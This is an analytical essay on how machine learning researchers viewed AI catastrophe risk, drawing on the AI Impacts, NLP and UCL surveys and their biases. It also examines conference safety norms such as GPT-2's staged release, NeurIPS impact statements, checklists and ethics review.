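We can infer very little about the other researchers' answers from the median. Suppose seven researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 61%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 14%, the same as the real figures for 2022. The median would also be 5% if all seven had agreed on that figure.

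The real respondents were more like the first group. A quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. On the scale Hendrycks and Mazeika used, a 10% chance of catastrophe means that advanced AI would have only one nine of reliability (90%).

Concern also rose between 2016 and 2022 in a way the median doesn't reflect. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts every respondent's answer in both years. The share of researchers who thought an extremely bad outcome was at least 50% likely rose from 3% to 9%. The median stayed at 5% because it doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are. The mean, which does depend on them, rose from 9% to 14%.

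Most of the researchers who worried about AI also saw potential for good outcomes. On average, respondents gave good outcomes a 50% chance and bad outcomes 31%. Someone could expect AI to be good for humanity and still put the chance of disaster at one in ten.

Respondents might have counted disasters much less severe than extinction as "extremely bad", so AI Impacts asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and the median was 10%. The second median is oddly higher, since the first question covered every way AI could cause such an outcome, including loss of control.

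Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, said the difference might have arisen only because different people answered the two questions. Grace thought it more important that both numbers were high, which suggested that respondents hadn't been using "extremely bad" for milder disasters.

### Growing support for safety research

AI Impacts also repeated the 2016 question about safety research, using the original definition of the term. In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016 by AI Impacts' count. Grace and colleagues had originally published the 2016 figure as 48%.

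| Priority for AI safety research | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 30% | 33% |

The share who wanted "more" was the same in 2016 and 2022. All of the growth was among people who wanted "much more", whose share more than doubled. Because AI Impacts kept the original definition, the rise between 2016 and 2022 can't be due to a change in wording. It's less clear how much of the rise had happened by 2019.

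Researchers also took Russell's argument more seriously in 2022 than in 2016. In the later survey, 82% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 21% placed the problem among the most important in the field, up from 5%. The share who thought the problem was less valuable to work on than other problems fell from 63% to 40%, and the share who thought it was more valuable rose from 8% to 27%.

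These answers seem to conflict with Steinhardt's remark that the median machine learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for the Philosophy approach to AI risk. Russell's argument is quite philosophical, since it starts from what any sufficiently capable system would do and cites no experiments. Yet the median respondent in 2022 thought it identified a very important problem. Steinhardt may still have been right about how researchers would react to such an argument in a seminar or paper, where they would expect evidence from real systems.

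### Catastrophe in the NLP Community Metasurvey

In May and June 2022, shortly before AI Impacts began collecting responses, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They limited their analysis to people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They got answers from 327 of the 6,323 people who qualified, about 5%.

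Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option because they wanted people to take a side, but respondents could also say that a question was badly posed or that they didn't know enough to answer. The percentages below cover only those who took a side and count weak agreement as agreement.

36% of respondents agreed that the decisions of AI systems could plausibly lead to a disaster this century that is "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". This isn't directly comparable with the 48% in the AI Impacts survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, because people differ on whether a 1% risk counts as plausible.

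The statement drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some said they would have agreed if it had mentioned something less extreme than all-out nuclear war, so the result probably understates how many were seriously worried about harm from AI. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, since people choose the data, the design and the uses of each system. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post about the results, respondents also had very different catastrophes in mind, such as a system malfunctioning in unfamiliar conditions and causing a weapons launch. A person could worry about that without believing an AI system would ever pursue goals of its own.

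Agreement was higher among women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%). Michael and colleagues suggested this might reflect the disproportionate harm that technology has already done to these groups. If so, concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe may support each other more than critics of AI safety assume.

As in the AI Impacts survey, respondents were often both worried and optimistic. Most (87%) thought future NLP research would have a positive impact on the world, and 23% of all respondents thought this but also found an AI catastrophe plausible.

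### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Respondents to the metasurvey also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement, which was the survey's most unusual feature. They chose from five ranges, such as 20–40%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. Michael and colleagues wanted to find false beliefs about the field. For example, a young researcher might avoid a subject she thinks important because she wrongly assumes that reviewers won't value it.

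This makes the guesses useful evidence about norms. In the earlier example of ten students who all worry about their language model but keep quiet, a normal survey would reveal the worry but not the reason for the silence. If each student also guessed how many of the others were worried, the survey would show that they underestimate the number.

Michael and colleagues found many large mistakes of this kind:

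| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other relevant fields | 82% | 53% |
| Better data and accuracy could, in principle, solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Ethical considerations can sometimes conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
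| Releasing a system that people can easily misuse is unethical | 59% | 57% |

Researchers overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale, benchmarks and technical solutions to ethical problems. One likely reason is that enthusiasts for large models were more prominent in public discussions. A researcher who doubted that a higher benchmark score justified a paper might have kept quiet, not realising that almost nine in ten of her colleagues shared some of her doubts.

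On AGI, by contrast, researchers knew the subject was controversial. In the survey, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views were split in a similar way. A researcher who avoided talking about AGI in 2022 therefore probably wasn't mistaken about what others thought. About four in ten of her colleagues thought that understanding AGI and its risks shouldn't be a significant priority, and some of them might have reviewed her papers.

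The guesses are also a reason to be careful with anyone's impression of the field, including Woodside and Hendrycks's. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, about 21 percentage points.

### Attitudes before ChatGPT

In 2019, two thirds of survey respondents wanted more safety research, which suggests that most machine learning researchers were not hostile to it. This was three years before Woodside and Hendrycks proposed changing the field's culture. Their more specific claim was about top researchers, and the surveys can't settle it because people who answered in 2019 had published less influential work on average than people who didn't.

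The surveys also suggest that field-builders needed to turn general support into research more than they needed to overcome outright hostility. Researchers were much more willing to say that society should do more safety research than to say that Russell's problem deserved more work than the other problems in their field. Similarly, Michael and colleagues noted that 82% of respondents supported drawing on other fields, but few seemed to do it. They suggested that people might like the idea without knowing how to get results from it. That fits Woodside and Hendrycks's view that sympathetic researchers lacked well-defined safety problems to start on.

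However, a lack of research problems can't be the only explanation. A large majority of NLP researchers thought their field focused too much on benchmarks, and they knew of plenty of other things to work on, but the field kept competing over benchmark scores. Researchers who wanted more safety research may likewise have kept doing whatever got their papers accepted.

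## What do the survey figures measure?

The most widely repeated figure from the 2022 survey is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Tristan Harris, a critic of technology companies, made it the main argument of a popular talk. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that over 700 top academics had answered the question behind the figure. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces the figure to the question about people losing control of AI. Only 162 people answered that question, and 81 of them put the chance at 10% or more. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which the popular version leaves out.

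It isn't obvious what we can infer from the 81 answers about the thousands of researchers who didn't answer, or whether those who did would have given similar answers to a slightly different question.

### How a survey can find twice as much worry as there is

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited to take a survey, and 200 of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. If 40% of those 200 reply, but only 10% of the other 800 do, the survey gets 80 replies from each group. Half of the respondents would then put the chance at 10% or more, although only a fifth of the invited researchers do. The response rate would be 16%, close to the 17% that AI Impacts got in 2022, and no one could detect the error from the replies alone.

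Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, we can only calculate the lowest and highest possible shares. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 4,109 of them didn't answer the question about losing control. If none of the 4,109 would have said 10% or more, the share among everyone contacted is 81 ÷ 4,271, or 1.9%. If all of them would have, it is (81 + 4,109) ÷ 4,271, or 98.1%.

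This range is wider than it needs to be. Sundin calculated a 4% response rate for the question by treating people who never saw it as if they had refused to answer. Because AI Impacts chose at random who saw each question, the 162 are roughly a random sample of the people who got that far in the survey. Half of them answered 10% or more, and we can assume about half of the others who took the survey would have done the same, give or take eight percentage points for chance. The table shows how this affects the range.

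| Whose views we treat as known | Number of people | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who answered the question | 162 | 2% | 98% |
| Those who finished the survey | 536 | 6% | 94% |
| Those who answered any of the survey | 738 | 9% | 91% |

Even the narrowest range is compatible with almost any view of the field. To narrow it further, we need evidence about the people who didn't respond. If 50% of respondents held a view but the true share was 20%, as in the example of the 1,000 researchers, then only about 14% of the people who didn't respond could hold it.

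Sundin also objected that the respondents didn't represent AI researchers in general, since all of them had published at one of two machine learning conferences. That is a fair criticism of headlines about "AI researchers", but it matters less here because Woodside and Hendrycks wanted to change the culture of the people who publish at those conferences.

### Who stayed away?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a clear example of non-response bias. He received the 2023 survey, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't take part either, because she generally ignores emails from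 strangers asking her to do more work. People who don't respond for that reason bias the results only if busy people's opinions differ from other people's.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She accepted that some people avoid the survey because of their views, but thought there were few of them. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did so, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace took this as a hint that about 10% of non-responders might have similar motives. If that was also true in 2022, if none of these people would have given 10% or more, and if the other non-responders resembled the respondents, the share giving 10% or more would fall only from 50% to about 46%.

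As in 2016, the organisers revealed little about the subject in advance. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire opened by describing a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" and didn't mention danger. Some people might have recognised the organisers, several of whom have links to the AI safety community. But when Grace tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, the response rate hardly changed. She noted that this wasn't a careful experiment.

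The most direct evidence comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked up public information about 369 people who responded to the 2023 survey and 589 who didn't. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among responders as among non-responders, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond than others, as Mitchell had guessed.

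These gaps probably didn't affect the main results much. Respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%. Highly cited researchers were about as likely as everyone else to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so a more balanced sample might have been slightly more worried. But Grace and colleagues could compare respondents with non-respondents only on careers and demographics, not on their views about extinction.

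In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI, so worried volunteers probably don't explain the 5% figure.

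This is a good argument, but it supports the median better than it supports the claim about half of researchers. The median among people who had thought little about the subject was 5%, so at most half of them gave 10% or more, and the true share might be much lower. The paper is also inconsistent about people who had thought a lot. In one table, 71% of them give an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in another their median is 5%.

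The defence is also weaker for 2022 than for 2023. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, so few can have left in annoyance when they reached the questions about extinction. In 2022, only 73% finished. If everyone who dropped out would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would be 36% of all 738 respondents, not 50%. They probably didn't all leave for that reason, since the survey was long and covered many subjects, but dropouts could have biased the 2022 result much more than the 2023 one.

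The true share of AI researchers who would have given a chance of 10% or more in 2022 could easily have been a third, so the survey can't support the claim that half would have. A share below 20% seems unlikely, because non-responders would have had to be very unconcerned. It is much safer to say that a substantial minority would have given a chance that high.

### How wording changes the answers

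A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or presented. The 2022 survey may contain an example. The median chance respondents gave of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10% when the question was about losing control of AI, but 5% when it was about AI in general, which includes loss of control.

AI Impacts suggested two explanations. One was chance, since different people answered the two questions and each group had only about 150. The other was the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. For example, someone might think a burst pipe flooding her kitchen is more likely than her kitchen flooding at all, because the burst pipe is easier to imagine. Similarly, people losing control of their machines might seem more plausible than "future AI advances" causing extinction in some unspecified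 way.

Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023. The median was again 5% among the 1,321 people who answered the general question and 10% among the 661 who answered the one about control. The two groups' answers were similar, though, with 47% of the first and 51% of the second giving at least 10%. The medians differ so much because people answer in round numbers. Few choose 7% or 8%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group answers 10% or more. A gap of four percentage points could be due to chance, even in groups of this size. The well-known difference in medians is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect. It mostly shows that a median of 10% may reflect little more worry than a median of 5%.

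Other questions in the same survey provide much stronger evidence. AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a given chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was within a given number of years. According to Grace, the first group's combined forecast in 2022 gave a 50% chance within 29 years, and the second group's gave the same chance within 46 years. The survey also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is nearly the same idea as outperforming humans at every task, but respondents expected a 50% chance of it by 2164, compared with 2060 for tasks. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the questions, such as the list of specific jobs that respondents considered before the occupation question.

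Estimates of extinction risk may be even more fragile. In a 2023 study by Karger and others, college graduates put the chance of extinction from AI almost a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Researchers who write 5% might also give a tiny number if asked this way.

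AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant a minuscule chance. People who had thought a lot about the subject didn't give lower figures than others, though they presumably had more practice with small probabilities. These points are reasonable, but the first assumes that a researcher has a fairly definite number in mind and only rounds it. Many respondents might have had no number in mind until they took the survey. For them, 5% could mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

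Any upward bias from the question wording matters less for comparisons over time, because it should be similar each year as long as the wording stays the same.

### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of these people in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the people they invited.

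O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common categories were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Only 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and 4% alignment and control.

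In a separate question, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a survey of the British public the year before, the figures were 57% and 28%.

The 3% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. One respondent worried about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable. O'Donovan and colleagues put this under disempowerment, not existential risk, though AI Impacts would have counted severe and permanent disempowerment as comparable to extinction. Another respondent wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team put under safety. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and safety add up to 12%, which is still a small minority. That total is an upper limit, because some answers were in more than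 one category and others had little to do with catastrophe. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team's judgement had shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

The UCL survey is more exposed to non-response bias than the AI Impacts surveys. It had a lower response rate and offered no payment. O'Donovan and colleagues say some self-selection is likely, but they don't report any comparison with people who didn't respond. The survey also covered a broader population, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so its results represent machine learning researchers less precisely.

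### Should anyone ask researchers for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts asked the wrong kind of question, treating researchers as if their expertise gave them a special ability to predict the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research that would do one. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey because its questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

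Dietterich also objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. This can make a risk look larger than the respondent thinks it is. If a researcher gives such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of leading to disaster if they do, her overall estimate is 5%, but the survey would record 10%. This is a real concern, since 24% of respondents in the UCL survey disagreed that AGI was inevitable. But it applies only to the question about AI's long-run impact. The two questions about extinction don't contain that assumption, and their median answers were at least as high.

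AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking researchers to guess. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey shows this is false. Governments also have to make decisions that depend on what AI will do, so they rely on somebody's guesses whether or not they admit it. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and says they should prompt more careful investigation, not be used as exact numbers. She also concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

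The first reason is convincing, because it needs only a rough answer from a reasonable number of researchers. The second is weaker. People who build AI systems might guess better than politicians, but the framing effects are large enough to suggest that nobody should base a policy on whether the figure is 5% or 10%.

The critics overstate how much the method hides. AI Impacts published the full distribution of answers and also asked about less extreme risks. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Misinformation and malicious use were also among the most common worries in the UCL survey, so the two teams found many of the same concerns despite disagreeing strongly about method.

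### Which figure is better evidence about culture?

The median estimate of 5% is the probability that the middle respondent gives to a catastrophe, while the 3% is the share of answers that mention existential risk when respondents can name any worry. The two figures are compatible, because every respondent could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name something else as their main worry. For example, a researcher might give extinction a 5% chance at some unspecified time in the future and be certain that criminals are already using AI for fraud. If asked for her main worry, she may well say fraud.

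The 3% is the more useful figure for understanding the field's culture. Researchers who rarely think of a risk are unlikely to give it much weight in a busy week before a conference deadline. A student has to think of a danger from her group's language model before she can raise it at a meeting. A probability she gives only in response to a survey question may never affect her work.

Still, the 3% measures safety culture only indirectly. Staff at a well-run nuclear plant might follow every safety procedure even if a meltdown isn't their main worry, though machine learning had few such procedures in 2022. The figure also covers only existential risk. A group could have a good safety culture around misuse and unreliable models without thinking about extinction.

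The post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* said that the seriousness of machine learning researchers in public seemed "wildly out of step" with the idea that half of them saw a 10% chance of catastrophe. In reply, someone questioned whether the survey supported that idea. Non-response bias and loosely held numbers could explain some of the mismatch. Another answer from the 2022 survey suggests that norms also contributed. According to Grace and colleagues, 59% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can believe this and still privately give catastrophe a 5% or 10% chance, but she would have good reason to expect scepticism if she brought it up.

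In the UCL survey, two thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Yet almost a quarter of respondents' worries were about what users do with AI, such as misusing it or trusting it too much, and far fewer were about how researchers and companies develop it. O'Donovan and colleagues saw some signs of a division of labour in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. Researchers who think this way could be very worried about AI without seeing any need to change their own work.

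## What did the field reward, and could conference rules change it?

Even a researcher who wanted to work on AI risk had to consider how it would affect her career. In 2022, a research career depended largely on publishing papers at the main conferences, preferably ones that other people cited. Beating earlier methods on a benchmark was one of the more reliable ways to get a paper accepted, because busy reviewers can quickly see that one score is higher than another.

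Submissions to NeurIPS also grew by an average of 34% a year between 2014 and 2020, according to *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021), while the acceptance rate stayed roughly the same. At that rate, the number of papers grows almost sixfold in six years, so a single accepted paper probably impressed employers less in 2020 than in 2014.

Citations rewarded methods that raised benchmark scores, because everyone who later tried to beat such a method had to cite it. A paper warning that some kind of system was easy to misuse gave other researchers no score to beat, unless it came with its own benchmark.

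Companies had a large influence too. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues found that almost four in ten papers at NeurIPS 2020 had an author from industry, and 13% had an author at Google. They thought industry's incentives probably affected many academics as well, since so many co-wrote papers with company researchers.

If the student who worries about fraudulent emails spends a year on the problem and solves it, most of the benefit goes to people who will never hear of her. If she can't publish the work, only her career suffers. She could present it at a safety workshop, but workshop papers usually count for less than conference papers. She can therefore think the risk is serious, want society to spend more on it, and still sensibly spend the year raising test scores. This may partly explain why so many survey respondents supported safety research in general but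 didn't think it was the most valuable thing to work on.

### The values of the most cited papers

Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied what the field valued by reading 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes the method. The team marked the values that authors appealed to, such as accuracy, novelty or efficiency, in each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, which came to more than 3,500 sentences in all. Two people marked 40% of the papers, and their agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

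Performance was the most common value in the machine learning papers that Birhane and colleagues studied. It appeared in 87% of the papers in a 2021 version of their study, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). In the version published in 2022, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, only 15% of the papers explained how their work connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed its possible harms.

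These figures don't show that 99% of the authors were indifferent to harm. Conference papers have strict page limits, and NeurIPS and ICML didn't ask authors to discuss harm at the time. The most cited papers may also differ from ordinary ones. But they are the right papers for learning what the field rewarded, because young researchers imitate them. A student who read all 100 would have learned that she could become one of her field's most influential researchers without mentioning possible harms.

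### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Researchers were also used to publishing their models with their papers, so that others could check and build on them. OpenAI broke with this habit in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, and the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions later. In its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company said that it had found minimal evidence of misuse so far, and had learned from the beneficial uses and from partnerships with other researchers.

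Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a more practical objection, that staged release delays benefits as well as harms. After GPT-2 came out, for example, a doctor at Imperial College London took only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts, and could have done so months earlier. Withholding a model also makes it harder for independent researchers to find its faults.

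The lack of misuse doesn't settle the dispute, because it could mean either that the delay gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The case is more informative about whether a norm of caution could spread. According to *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), a student with computing resources from Google reportedly reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to release his version either, partly to set a precedent for technology that people could misuse. Nobody had the authority to stop him, so OpenAI's example, or the argument behind it, seems to have had some influence.

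But his caution meant that other people couldn't check that his model worked. A student who withholds a model may get no credit for it, even though OpenAI could do the same and still be famous for its model. The norm was also fragile, because a single group with enough computing power could defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

### The broader impact statement of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the possible social consequences of the work, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it was not applicable.

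Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Authors effectively opted out in about 10% of the papers, and the rate ranged from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". Authors used words meaning "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, but it suggests that authors preferred to write about benefits. The harms they mentioned were mostly familiar, such as bias and threats to privacy.

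The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards, so a thorough discussion of harm didn't have to hurt a paper's chances. But GPT-3 was a major step towards more capable AI, and the statement came after the model was built, which shows how little a statement has to do with the direction of research.

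Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority of submitters spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement. More than 75% believed reviewers had ignored it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others were more positive, including one who said the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The sample was small and not random, so it is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each was.

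Authors behaved much as one would expect, given that NeurIPS required a statement but had told them it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of it. Two extra hours on an experiment would probably do more for a paper's chances than two extra hours on the statement.

### The checklist of 2021

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS had already used a checklist in 2019 to encourage authors to report their experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), only 34% of reviewers who answered a question about that earlier checklist found the answers useful for evaluating papers.

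The new checklist covered much more, including whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, though they could answer no. Any such discussion in the main text now counted towards the page limit, but NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other additions.

Discussions of societal impact soon became much less common. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found that only 32.9% of the papers from 2021 included one, compared with the roughly 90% that had attempted one the year before. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", which could have missed some discussions, but they read a dozen of the papers without these phrases and found none. Most researchers who wrote statements in 2020 would therefore probably not have done so by choice.

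Liu and colleagues also read a random sample of 231 of the 2021 discussions. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2.2% put one into effect. Authors often attributed the harm to malicious users or biased data, or left it for practitioners and future researchers to deal with. Some argued that their paper carried only the same risks as every other paper on the subject. That can be true of each paper in a field whose combined effect is dangerous, but the argument leaves nobody responsible for the combined effect.

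Other questions on the checklist were about specific facts, such as whether authors who hired people online to label data or take part in experiments had reported the estimated hourly wage. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) called this an "actionable approach" and pointed out that the limited guidance for the 2020 statements included no explicit request for pay rates. An author already knows the wage and a reviewer can look for it in the paper, which isn't true of a new algorithm's effect on society.

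### What ethics reviewers changed

NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020. Reviewers can flag a paper that raises an ethical problem, and people with expertise in subjects such as privacy, fairness or law then comment on it. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog, quotes the organisers' account of the first year. Thirteen papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics reviewers, and the organisers rejected four "because of ethical considerations" and conditionally accepted seven. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS couldn't reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021, so the four rejections may have had other reasons.

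In 2021 NeurIPS extended ethics review to every flagged paper, with Samy Bengio and Inioluwa Deborah Raji in charge. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, called the process "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers conditionally accepted eight papers, whose authors made the required changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. About three quarters of all submissions were not accepted, so authors had far more reason to worry about technical review than ethics review.

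She also couldn't easily predict whether anyone would flag her paper. In an experiment that year, two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Flagging at random would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on average. The committees therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but most flags depended on who happened to review the paper. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented.

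The next year's organisers had similar trouble. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers had flagged 115 papers in the main part of the conference without choosing a category of concern. The organisers checked these by hand and found no apparent ethical problem in 103.

The share of papers flagged for ethics concerns fell from 4.37% to 3.77% in 2023, and NeurIPS's ethics chairs interpreted this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A simpler explanation is that the review form changed. In 2023, reviewers in the main part of the conference had to name a specific concern when they flagged a paper. The chairs counted 80 papers that reviewers had flagged in 2022 without naming one, and excluding those would lower the 2022 rate to 3.6%.

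Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews from 2021 and found that reviewers recommended adding text in 67% of them and removing something in 6%. In about half, reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked for steps to reduce it.

The best evidence on whether ethics review changes research comes from ICLR, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics, that didn't get in or that the authors withdrew, and that later reappeared in public. They compared the two versions of each paper:

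| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 papers included some substantial improvements, such as new safety evaluations, consent from participants and restrictions on access to data. But in a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One author they interviewed said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

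The figure of 83% of papers without real changes probably overstates the failure somewhat. Many flags at NeurIPS were mistakes, and if the same is true at ICLR, some authors were right to change nothing. Nishi and colleagues also couldn't count people who abandoned a project because of a flag. But some of the 76 papers may have improved for unrelated reasons. Even with generous allowances for these uncertainties, ethics review seems to have changed how authors described their work more often than it changed the work.

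### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The main conferences have kept these rules, and other conferences have copied them. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on NeurIPS's.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and rejects papers without one before review, according to the instructions reprinted in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a submission about fusion reactors. But it tells reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper. NeurIPS doesn't require a section on broader impacts, and didn't in 2025. Authors must also follow a code of ethics, which the conference introduced in 2023. The code rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and says that people who release models with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards. The second rule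 resembles OpenAI's caution with GPT-2, which was controversial.

ICML requires an impact statement, but its 2026 rules provide one that authors can copy word for word when the consequences of their work are well established. It says that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In a draft of *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a paper on AI agents that build their own tools, the impact statement consists of the conference's instructions for writing one.

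At both conferences, ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but can't reject it. The organisers can do so in extreme cases.

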